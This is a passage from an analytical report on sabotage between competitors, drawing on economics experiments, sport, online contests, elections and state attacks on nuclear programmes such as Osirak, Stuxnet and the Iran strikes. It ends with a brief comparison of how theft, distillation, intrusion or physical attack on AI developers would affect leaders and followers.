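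Men expected and committed more sabotage than women, even when everyone knew their opponent's score. Dato and Nieken then showed a new group how much sabotage earlier participants had chosen in similar positions. In this group, men and women expected similar amounts of sabotage and chose similar amounts. The difference in sabotage also disappeared when participants could choose a response to each possible level of sabotage and so didn't have to guess. Because the experimenters changed what participants knew, this is better evidence than a correlation between fear and sabotage. It suggests that men sabotaged more in this contest because they expected more sabotage from their opponents, not because they had a stronger wish to win.

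### What a larger prize does

Other experiments measure the amount of sabotage without letting anyone choose a target. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), 336 students played in groups of four, one as employer and three as workers. In the main version, the employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay. Each worker then chose up to 100 units of effort and up to 50 units of sabotage, and each unit of sabotage reduced the output of each of the other two workers by one unit. The game lasted 30 rounds, and participants earned about €19 on average.

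| Gap in pay (Talers) | Predicted increase in sabotage over equal pay | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose with the prize spread, as Lazear had predicted, but only about half as steeply as in his model. The first 48 Talers of spread added more sabotage than the next 144. Having a prize to compete for seems to have mattered more than its size. But employers chose the spreads themselves, so groups with large spreads may have differed in other ways.

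Larger prizes also brought little extra output. Widening the prize gap by 100 Talers raised each worker's effort by 11 units and sabotage by 4. Since every worker suffered sabotage from two others, average output rose by only 3 units. Employers seem to have noticed the problem, because they chose unequal pay about 85 percent of the time when sabotage was impossible but only 59 percent when it was possible. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar response in a two-player experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, in which employers chose smaller prize spreads when sabotage could destroy the victim's entire output.

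In many offices, people sabotage colleagues by assessing their work unfairly. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), participants stuffed envelopes and were paid either for their individual output or through a tournament. In some sessions they also assessed one another's work, and could report too few envelopes or mark down their quality. The tournament increased effort only in sessions without peer assessment. When participants could assess one another, they expected unfair assessments and worked less.

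Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, used this design outside the laboratory, with professional vegetable packers in rural West Bengal. The packers competed under pay schemes with the same total prize money but different gaps between the winner and the rest. When an impartial expert judged their work, larger gaps led them to pack more, though less carefully, and nearly all of them preferred the larger gaps when given a choice. When the packers judged one another, they undercounted rivals' output and marked down its quality, and they did so much more when the gaps were larger. This sabotage offset the gains in productivity.

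Most packers then chose the more equal schemes, and they still avoided the steep ones when Dugar and Kamei increased the total prize money. Münster's model predicts that the prospect of sabotage can keep able people out of a contest. The packers' choices show that people give up potential earnings to avoid sabotage, but not that the most able people are the most likely to do this.

According to Dato and Nieken, Leibbrandt and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem with affirmative action when they introduced gender quotas into tournaments where contestants could sabotage one another. Women were reluctant to enter because they expected sabotage, which undermined a policy meant to bring them in.

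### Sabotage with nothing to win

Some people sabotage others even when they can't earn anything by it. When pay was equal in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage cost the saboteur money and had no effect on what anyone won, so the model predicted none. With neutral wording, workers still chose an average of 5.7 units, about half as much as under unequal pay.

In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants earned a fixed wage, but some still paid to damage others' work or inflate their own results because doing so improved their rank. Creating a sense of group identity discouraged sabotage among peers but increased rivalry within the group. Sabotage is usually defined as aiming at a material gain, but here the gain was status. Removing a contest's prize may therefore not remove the motive for sabotage if the ranking is still published.

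Harbring and Irlenbusch also tested whether plainer instructions would reduce sabotage. The usual instructions asked workers to choose two numbers, A and B. Another version described employers and employees and called the destructive choice "sabotage". With that version, average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. Most of the drop came under equal pay, where workers had nothing to gain from sabotage. There it fell from 5.7 units to 2.3, but under unequal pay it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The new wording also set the whole game in a workplace, so the word "sabotage" may not account for the whole drop.

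Letting the employer and workers exchange messages had a larger effect. Average sabotage fell to 4.4 units, partly because groups often agreed on high, equal pay. The agreements held only while the players expected to meet again, and the reduction in sabotage disappeared in the last round.

### Larger groups

Konrad argued that sabotage should decline as the number of contestants grows, because attacking one rival also helps all the others. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, tested sabotage in lottery contests with a maximum of three or five players, each of whom had a fixed chance of taking part. The players' combined performance determined the size of a donation to charity, so sabotage also reduced the donation.

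People sabotaged less in larger groups, as the theory predicted, but they sabotaged more than predicted in groups of three, four and five. Stäbler concludes that sabotage is not necessarily limited to small contests. Each act of sabotage hurt all the other players, so nobody could leave the attack on a particular rival to someone else and still share the benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test Konrad's argument, and we can't tell from it whether several laggards would each wait for another to attack the leader.

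Stäbler also compared telling players how many rivals they had with keeping the number secret. Secrecy raised combined performance when there was at least a 6 percent chance that a player had no rivals, because players who didn't know they were alone kept working. It generally didn't change the average amount of sabotage. Like Gürtler and colleagues' concealed standings, it protected productive work without removing the motive to attack.

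### Small stakes and weak attacks

All the laboratory experiments involved small sums. In Harbring and colleagues' contest, winning a round was worth 83 cents more than losing it, and an attack cost less than half a cent. The results from West Bengal suggest that sabotage also happens outside artificial tasks, but a packer who marks down a colleague's work still risks little. A government that attacks a rival's AI programme could lose far more than it spent on the attack, so people who sabotage a favourite when little is at stake might still leave a powerful rival alone.

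Retaliation in the laboratory was similarly mild. When Harbring and colleagues revealed who the saboteurs were, a victim could respond only with the same small act of sabotage or by working harder. Even this reduced attacks on a lone favourite, which suggests that models without retaliation overstate the danger to the leader. The experiment did not test much stronger retaliation, which might deter more attacks or start a longer exchange of them. The favourites also could not spend money on defence. Simulated crisis games about AI allow a wider range of responses, but they are hard to repeat often enough to isolate a cause.

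The laboratory attacks were also mostly too weak to put a leader out of contention. In Harbring and colleagues' contest, sabotage by both rivals raised a favourite's cost of effort by only 40 percent. Falk and colleagues allowed an attack that destroyed everything the victim had produced, but their main comparisons varied the prizes and whether sabotage was possible, not the size of a lead. An experiment would have to vary both the lead and the strength of the attack to test whether a growing lead discourages limited attacks but encourages decisive ones.

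## Evidence from sport, online contests and election campaigns

Athletes, designers and politicians compete for much more than the few euros at stake in a laboratory, but nobody keeps a full list of their sabotage. Researchers rely on records kept for other purposes, such as referees' reports or a website's database of ratings. These records show what a player did but seldom why, which makes sabotage hard to identify because an act must be deliberate to count.

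| Record | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Judo penalties | Illegal blocking, stalling and grip-breaking | An outclassed fighter may have little choice but to defend |
| Football fouls and cards | Illegal play that the referee punishes | The team without the ball has more chances to foul |
| Interference in horse races | Riding that the stewards find at fault | Some of it is careless, not deliberate |
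| Hostile ratings | Zero-star ratings for rivals | The rater may honestly dislike the work |
| Negative advertising | Attacks on a rival | Accurate criticism looks the same as a smear |

Red-card records can even attribute sabotage to the wrong team. In the 2006 World Cup final, Italy's Marco Materazzi provoked Zinedine Zidane of France, who attacked him and was sent off. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, call this successful sabotage by Italy, which played the rest of the match against ten men, but a count of red cards would attribute it to France.

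Negative advertising poses a different problem because it can help the public. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey mentions advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out that its larger rival, Campbell's, sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate. Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5 percent. The advertisements fit the definition of sabotage because they damaged a competitor for profit, but they also told shoppers something many of them wanted to know.

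### Stronger opponents in judo and football

A judo fighter who kicks an opponent's hand away, bends back a finger to break a grip, or avoids fighting can receive a penalty called a shido. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, collected data on the penalties from all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 World Championships. Fighters received more penalties when their opponent ranked higher, and slightly fewer when they ranked higher themselves.

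Between the two championships, the judo federation made the first shido only a warning, where previously it had given the opponent a small score. The average number of shidos per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, although it had been falling before the change. The share of fighters with two or more rose from 10 to 30 percent, even though the penalty for two shidos had not changed. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used up the warning early, when they first got into difficulty, and then had more time to receive more shidos.

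In the regression, facing the highest-ranked fighter in a weight class instead of the lowest-ranked had nearly three-quarters as large an effect on sabotage as the rule change. Some of this effect may come from fighters being under pressure rather than choosing to sabotage, since the rules also penalise excessive defence. A judo fighter has only one opponent, so the result shows which of the two suffers more sabotage, but not whom a saboteur would target among several rivals.

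The regression also can't show whether close fights involve more sabotage, because it gives each fighter's rank a separate effect. If the stronger fighter's rank rises and the weaker one's falls by the same amount, the regression can only shift penalties from the stronger fighter to the weaker, leaving their combined tendency to sabotage unchanged.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) suggest that the weaker of two players sabotages more because, in the model mentioned earlier, it substitutes sabotage for productive effort. An early version of the study, by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, tested this on 765 matches in Germany's Bundesliga between 2005 and 2008. They identified favourites from betting odds, and measured productive effort by successful tackles and sabotage by each team's share of the fouls. Favourites relied more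 on tackles and underdogs more on fouls.

The argument rests on costs, because in a two-player contest both sides gain equally from moving the result one unit in their own favour. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose effort e and sabotage s together cost a player

ae²/2 + s²/2 + es/2

where a is 1 for the favourite and 1.5 for the underdog, who finds productive effort harder. The last term makes each activity more tiring the more a player does of the other. Let K be what either player gains from one more unit of effort or sabotage.

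1. Each player adds effort until ae + s/2 = K, and sabotage until s + e/2 = K.
2. For the favourite, this gives 0.67K of effort and 0.67K of sabotage.
3. For the underdog, it gives 0.40K of effort and 0.80K of sabotage.

Work is harder for the underdog, so it works less and has more energy left for sabotage. Without the last term, both players would choose the same amount of sabotage. The evidence from fouls fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that favourites tend to have the ball more, which gives underdogs more opportunities to foul even if they are no more inclined to.

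*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a later study of European football, found that favourites who were losing badly increased their unsporting play more than losing underdogs did. These favourites were behind on the scoreboard, but they had so little chance of recovering that they may have fouled out of frustration rather than to catch up.

### Choosing among hundreds of rivals

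Threadless, a website that holds weekly T-shirt design contests, lets saboteurs choose their target. Designers anonymously rate one another's entries from zero to five stars, and the company picks the winners from among the highest-rated designs. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) analysed 38 million ratings of more than 150,000 designs over ten years in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*.

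The researchers compared how often each designer gave zero stars in weeks when they had entered the contest and in weeks when they had not. They also compared the ratings each design received from competitors with those from designers not competing that week. These comparisons distinguish sabotage from habitual harshness and from deserved zeros, but they miss milder sabotage, such as giving two stars to a design that deserves four.

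On average, designers were slightly less likely to give a zero when they were competing, but the effect depended on their skill, which Riedl and colleagues measured by the average rating of a designer's earlier work. Their estimates imply the following changes for strong designers (3.5 stars) and weak ones (1.5 stars).

| Rater | Target | Change in the chance of a zero when the rater is competing |
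|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Up 4 percentage points |
| Weak | Strong | Up 1 point |
| Strong | Weak | No change |
| Weak | Weak | Down 2 points |

Strong designers are the main targets, as in judo, but here they are also the main saboteurs. The number of contestants may explain the difference. A weak designer who sabotages one leading entry is still behind many others, while a strong designer might win by doing so. Similarly, in the earlier example with Gumbel-distributed luck, an attack on the leader helped the second-placed player more than it helped the third.

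When Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a zero, relative to other designers. They still gave fewer zeros than other designers on average, so the larger prize made them less lenient but did not turn most of them into saboteurs. Even so, Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed the winner in 12 percent of all contests and 25 percent of close ones.

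Konrad's theory suggests that sabotage should hardly matter in contests this large, because each attack helps so many other contestants. But in an earlier version of the study, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019) found more sabotage in larger contests. One likely reason is that giving a rival a zero takes only a click, so a designer can attack many rivals with little effort. In their model, each attack also makes the next one more worthwhile, so a designer who sabotages one strong rival sabotages all of them.

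The ratings can also be used to test Münster's suggestion that sabotage drives away the most able contestants. For each standard deviation of sabotage they suffered, the most skilled fifth of designers were about 12 percent more likely to enter the following week, while the least skilled fifth were 16 percent less likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers find fierce competition engaging. But an anonymous zero on a T-shirt design is a mild attack, and designers with more to lose might react differently.

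### More interference in closer races

Horse racing provides better evidence on the amount of sabotage, because organisers make some races, called handicaps, more even by having better horses carry more weight. In *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, Brown and Chowdhury (2016) studied 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, about 60 percent of them handicaps. The favourite won 41 percent of the ordinary races and 28 percent of the handicaps.

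Stewards found riders at fault for interfering with another horse in 1,099 cases, or 0.46 percent of runners in ordinary races and 0.68 percent in handicaps. After Brown and Chowdhury controlled for factors such as prize money, distance and the horse's age, the odds of interference were 57 percent higher in handicaps. The same jockeys were also more likely to interfere in handicaps than in other races, so the difference isn't due only to rougher riders entering more handicaps.

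If closeness causes interference, close races should have more of it whether or not they are handicaps. Brown and Chowdhury measured closeness by the spread of the betting odds and found this pattern in both kinds of race. Controlling for closeness reduced the estimated effect of handicapping by about a quarter, so something else about handicaps may also matter, or the odds may be an imperfect measure of closeness.

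Part of the increase may have causes other than sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury excluded accidents but included careless riding. In one of their examples, a jockey received a two-day suspension for letting his horse drift to the right into the runner-up. Horses in a close race run nearer to one another, so the same carelessness causes more interference. Accidents were also slightly more common in handicaps, as this explanation would predict. Stewards may also watch close finishes more carefully.

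Riders who interfered tended to be on favoured horses, and they finished about 1.4 places higher than the betting market had predicted. That probably overstates the benefit of interfering, because a horse running unexpectedly well has more rivals to pass and more chances to get in their way. The study doesn't test whether riders single out the strongest horse.

Football shows a similar pattern as the score changes. In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, yellow cards were most common when one goal separated the teams, a margin small enough for a single foul to change the result. Del Corral and colleagues also found that red cards generally became less likely as the goal difference grew.

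### When leaders have more to protect

In 1995 Spain's football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, but a draw still earned one. A leading team that conceded an equaliser now lost two points instead of one, while the trailing team still gained only one by equalising.

*Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) compared teams' behaviour in a league that had changed its incentives with the same teams' behaviour in a competition that had not. Teams in the league attacked more, as the league had hoped, but they also committed substantially more sabotage, and the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders and allowed fewer attempts at goal. The fouls are more relevant evidence here than the extra defenders, because defending in numbers isn't sabotage.

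Del Corral and colleagues point out that a tougher rule on tackles from behind also took effect in the later of the two seasons in that study. To avoid this problem, they compared the last season under the old points system with the first under the new one, and counted red cards separately for teams that were winning and teams that were not.

| Team's position | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
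|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Red cards for winning teams nearly doubled, while those for losing teams fell. Losing teams still received more, and the two counts are comparable because whenever one team is ahead, its opponent is behind. After del Corral and colleagues controlled for the circumstances of each match, the overall chance of a red card did not change significantly, so the larger reward for winning had mainly changed which teams committed the offences.

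Leading does not always have this effect. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017) tested predictions from existing theory on football ties played over two matches. The theory suggested that winners of the first match would try harder in the second because they were closer to the prize, and would sabotage their opponents to protect the lead. It also suggested that losers of the first match would take more risks in the second. The data supported none of these predictions.

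The two sets of results are compatible, because the Spanish studies show how leaders responded when a lead became more valuable, not that being ahead by itself leads to sabotage. But the null result is a reason not to expect every leader to attack or every laggard to gamble.

### Attacks in election campaigns

Both frontrunners and laggards have attacked their rivals in elections. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the example of an advertisement from Britain's 1997 election campaign, in which the Conservatives, who were far behind in the polls, gave the Labour leader, Tony Blair, demonic eyes. In 1972, President Nixon was the favourite when his re-election committee planned the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex. Such cases do not show whether frontrunners or laggards attack more often.

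*Do campaign contributions fuel political sabotage?* (Lagziel, Raveh and Zhang, 2025) examines how money affects candidates' attacks on each other. In theory, contributions could raise or lower the share of attacks in a campaign, because they pay for positive advertising too. Donors may give more when a race is close, and candidates in close races may have more reason to attack whatever their budgets. A correlation between money and negative advertising could therefore reflect the closeness of the race.

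Minchuk and Raveh (2025), in *Can term limits reduce political sabotage?*, study negative campaigning in elections for governor. A term limit can make winning less valuable because the winner can't hold the office for as long. Lazear's theory would then predict fewer attacks. The study is about how much candidates attack, so its results would not tell us whether they target the frontrunner.

### Strong targets in close contests

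Field evidence supports both patterns, but in different contests. Stronger players suffer more sabotage in judo, German football and the Threadless contests. Sabotage is also more common in closer horse races, and in European football matches while the score is close. The two findings may look contradictory, because a much stronger player makes a contest less close.

The simplified model of favourites and underdogs shows how they are compatible. In an even match, where a is 1 for both players, each commits 0.67K of sabotage. If one player then becomes weaker, so that its a rises to 1.5, a unit of effort or sabotage is less likely to change the result. If this reduces K by a fifth, the underdog commits 0.64 times the original K of sabotage and the favourite 0.53 times. The favourite suffers more than the underdog, but both suffer less than in the even match. Prinz and colleagues found something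 similar in the Bundesliga, where underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls but matches between unequal teams were less intense.

On this evidence, a leader is in most danger from rivals close enough to catch it, but almost all the attacks in these data are limited ones. A foul, a bump or a zero-star rating rarely removes a strong competitor from the contest, and officials punish more dangerous acts severely. In judo, a fighter who endangers an opponent can be disqualified from the whole tournament, and only one of the 1,422 fights ended that way. Sport is therefore weak evidence of what rivals would do if a single attack could eliminate a leader they had no other hope of catching.

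## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

No referee can penalise a state for attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and a single raid may set the programme back by years. Such attacks are the best-documented cases of states sabotaging a technology that could decide a future war. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so.

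Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict, although this checked only the calculations.

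Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey of the cases, describes attacks on facilities in or serving five states (Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Israel). Officials elsewhere discussed striking at least six others (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and the Soviet Union) but never did. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) counts more than two dozen states that have had a nuclear programme with a military side, so most programmes never provoked an attack. Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

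None of the three predictors measures whether the target is ahead. The study couldn't have tested this properly, because it covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, and after 1945 every such state was behind at least one other state. The results therefore help explain which laggards other states fear, but they don't show whether laggards attack leaders.

### Early strikes on single sites

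Estimates of how long the best-known attacks delayed their targets vary widely.

| Target | Attackers | Date | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied Germany | Britain, the United States and the Norwegian resistance | 1942–44 | A few months from the 1943 bombing |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel | June 1981 | From none to 15 years |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel | September 2007 | No figure, but Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
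| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | Probably the United States and Israel | Discovered in 2010 | From very little to two years |
| Several nuclear sites in Iran | Israel and the United States | June 2025 | From a few months to two years |

The Norwegian heavy-water plant was the main bottleneck in Germany's programme. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942, but Norwegian saboteurs damaged it in February 1943, and Allied bombers hit it that November. When Germany tried to move the heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

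Many Allied scientists wrongly believed that Germany was ahead, so the attackers thought they were attacking the frontrunner. Germany had in fact decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the American project was soon far larger. Rivals can therefore attack a state because they mistakenly think it is ahead, much as a state in the earlier game of hidden investment could be attacked without having a weapons programme.

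Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it started running. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more about the site. The raid seems to have ended the project, but a civil war began in Syria less than four years later, so we can't attribute all of Syria's later lack of nuclear progress to the raid.

Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and that neither was about to build a bomb. Larger programmes are harder to stop. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because American planners didn't know about them. A rival therefore has its best chance of stopping a programme early, when the rival also has the least evidence of what the programme is for.

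### Did the Osirak raid slow Iraq down?

Israel tried covert methods before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979, damaging reactor parts bound for Iraq. They may also have killed several engineers working for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes.

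Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Reiter doubts it caused much delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material. French technicians worked there continuously and would probably have noticed any diversion, and France could then have cut off the fuel. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that even if Iraq had evaded every inspection, it would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one weapon.

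The raid may also have made Iraq more determined. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer described the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, USC Dornsife).

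However, Reiter reports that in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid, Saddam Hussein had ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. The two accounts are compatible if little came of the order at first, but the order weakens the claim that the raid created his ambition. It is more plausible that the raid turned a vague ambition into an organised programme.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq never got a bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that a modest delay was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq before it could finish a bomb. Ford, writing for the History News Network in 2004, concluded that the raid delayed Iraq without changing Saddam's mind. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's justification, since it destroyed the reactor.

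Pollack's argument depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact. If Reiter is right about the inspections, Iraq probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1991. Israel also couldn't have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and provoke a war that exposed his programme. CNAS (2012), an American think tank, describes how Iraq moved its work to dispersed, undeclared sites after the raid, and how inspectors who got access after the war were shocked by its progress. Without that war, Iraq might have built a bomb, and the raid might now be blamed for it.

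Victims in Klunover's model only replace the output they lose, but Iraq seems to have done more than that, because the attack made it want the prize more. Contest models usually fix the value of the prize in advance, so they leave out the danger that an attack will increase the victim's desire to win.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is, so she doesn't expect every target to respond as Iraq did. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding isn't worth the expense. One that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more to lose by giving up, so an attack may push it into building a weapon.

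### Iran after Stuxnet and the bombing

Iran's programme was much more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's when its enemies began to sabotage it. The best-known covert operation used Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged around a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. American officials estimated it set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but some experts thought Iran had replaced the lost centrifuges quickly.

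Lists of attacks on nuclear programmes are probably fairly complete for air raids but not for covert sabotage, which a state may be more willing to try against a dangerous rival. Outside researchers discovered Stuxnet because it spread to computers far from its target. If it had not spread, Iran might have continued to blame faulty equipment, and the attack might be missing from these lists.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a military strike on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied. One of their reasons was that Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Another was that bombing probably wouldn't work, because Iran had spread its facilities over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild.

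Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The attack is consistent with the statistical finding about earlier conflict, since Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile and air attacks in 2024. It gives more support to the doubts about effectiveness. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, much longer campaign.

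Five months later, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who said that key sites were badly damaged but warned that Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs. Ynet's Hebrew report of the same day quoted specialists who thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year.

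The attacks have also made what remains of Iran's programme harder to monitor. The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had no information on Iran's stockpile and had been unable to inspect the bombed facilities. In October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he had seen no evidence of Iran repairing them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But a state that expects more bombing may prefer to build elsewhere. In November, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency didn't know the exact location of an underground site in Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material.

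Nobody outside Iran can yet measure the delay to its nuclear programme with much confidence. If rivals attack on suspicion, as in the model of hidden investment, an attack that leads a state to hide its programme may make another attack more likely.

### Attacks that governments decided against

The two largest programmes that rivals discussed attacking both succeeded. Debs and Monteiro mention senior American officials who argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could get the bomb, which it tested in 1949. Some Americans still called for a preventive strike in the 1950s.

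In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme. His options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before anyone had attacked. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the 1969 border crisis, but it too held back.

Fuhrmann argues that the United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme, and later North Korea's, partly because of the military consequences it expected. India came closer to attacking. Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but the government, fearing international condemnation among other things, called it off at the last minute.

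These decisions are hard to reconcile with the statistical analysis by Fuhrmann and Kreps, who concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. Their question may explain part of the difference. They studied why states attack or seriously consider attacking, which includes a government that plans a raid and then cancels it for fear of retaliation. The prospect of retaliation could therefore strongly affect which programmes a state bombs, even if it has little effect on which ones the state considers attacking.

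Debs and Monteiro offer a reason why strong states get the bomb and weak ones usually don't. A weak state has more to gain from nuclear weapons, but its rivals also lose less by attacking it.

Suppose a nuclear programme costs 20 and a successful attack would destroy it, with the following made-up figures.

| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| State's gain from having the bomb | 60 | 30 |
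| Rival's loss if the state gets the bomb | 60 | 30 |
| Rival's cost of attacking | 40 | 90 |

Both states would like to build the bomb, because each would gain more than 20. The rival would attack the weak state, since 40 is less than 60, but would leave the strong one alone. A powerful ally could deter the attack by raising the rival's losses from attacking the weak state above 60. Debs and Monteiro find no relatively weak state that got the bomb without a nuclear-armed ally committed to retaliating on its behalf.

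As in the earlier case of visible investment, a weak state that expects an attack may give up its programme or never start one. Counting attacks therefore understates the influence of preventive threats. It's hard to say by how much, because states also abandon programmes when their security improves or the expense becomes too great.

### Weak states that targeted stronger ones

Most attacks on nuclear programmes were made by the leader against a laggard, whereas in the contests described earlier, laggards usually had reason to attack the leader. Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, bombed Iraq and Syria to stop them from catching up, and later bombed Iran with the United States for the same reason. This resembles Gürtler and Münster's example in which the leaders put an underdog too far behind to become a threat. It also fits the commitment problem, in which the side that is stronger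 today attacks because it fears losing its advantage.

Weaker states have wanted to attack stronger ones too. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, during the crisis of 1967. After the Osirak raid, Libya hoped to strike Dimona in retaliation, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin.

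These states had a motive to attack but lacked the means. Fuhrmann notes that a weak state often can't destroy a rival's programme without help from its allies, and so is less likely to consider an attack. The lack of successful attacks on nuclear leaders is therefore poor evidence that a lead discourages attacks. A major power that had fallen behind in one technology might still have aircraft, missiles and intelligence services that Libya lacked.

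A rival considering an attack would have to consider how the leader could retaliate. Once the leader has nuclear weapons, even a powerful rival may not dare to attack. A leader whose technology can't yet protect it lacks this deterrent. The United States was in that position only briefly, and a world war was under way for almost all of that time. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, less than four years after entering the war, while the Soviet Union, its most capable future rival, was still an ally.

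### Soviet espionage and the American lead

The Soviet Union stole from the American project rather than bombing it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed detailed information about its design to Soviet intelligence, and several other spies in the project supplied more. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was closely modelled on the American design.

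Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one, so without espionage the gap might have been five or six years. On these figures, espionage removed between a fifth and a third of the American lead. It couldn't remove all of it, because Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories.

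Theft like this levelled the contest by helping the laggard. It does not meet economists' definition of sabotage, since the United States could build just as many bombs afterwards as before. It was also much less risky than an attack, since an air raid on Los Alamos would have started a war. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, too late for the United States to recover the time it had lost.

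American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two months later, so a government that had planned a precaution taking those four years would not have finished it in time.

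## Spying on and attacks against AI developers

Soviet spies narrowed the American nuclear lead by copying secrets, without damaging the American programme. Most known hostile acts against leading AI companies also involve copying. Rivals can also break into a developer's computers or damage its buildings, which affects each side differently.

| Act | Effect on the follower | Effect on the leader |
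|---|---|---|
| Stealing designs or models | Catches up | Keeps everything it had |
| Copying a model through its answers (distillation) | Catches up, but only towards models it can use | May lose customers, but its models still work |
| Cyber intrusion | Catches up if the intruder copies files | Falls back if the intruder deletes or alters them |
| Physical attack on a data centre | No direct gain | Falls back |

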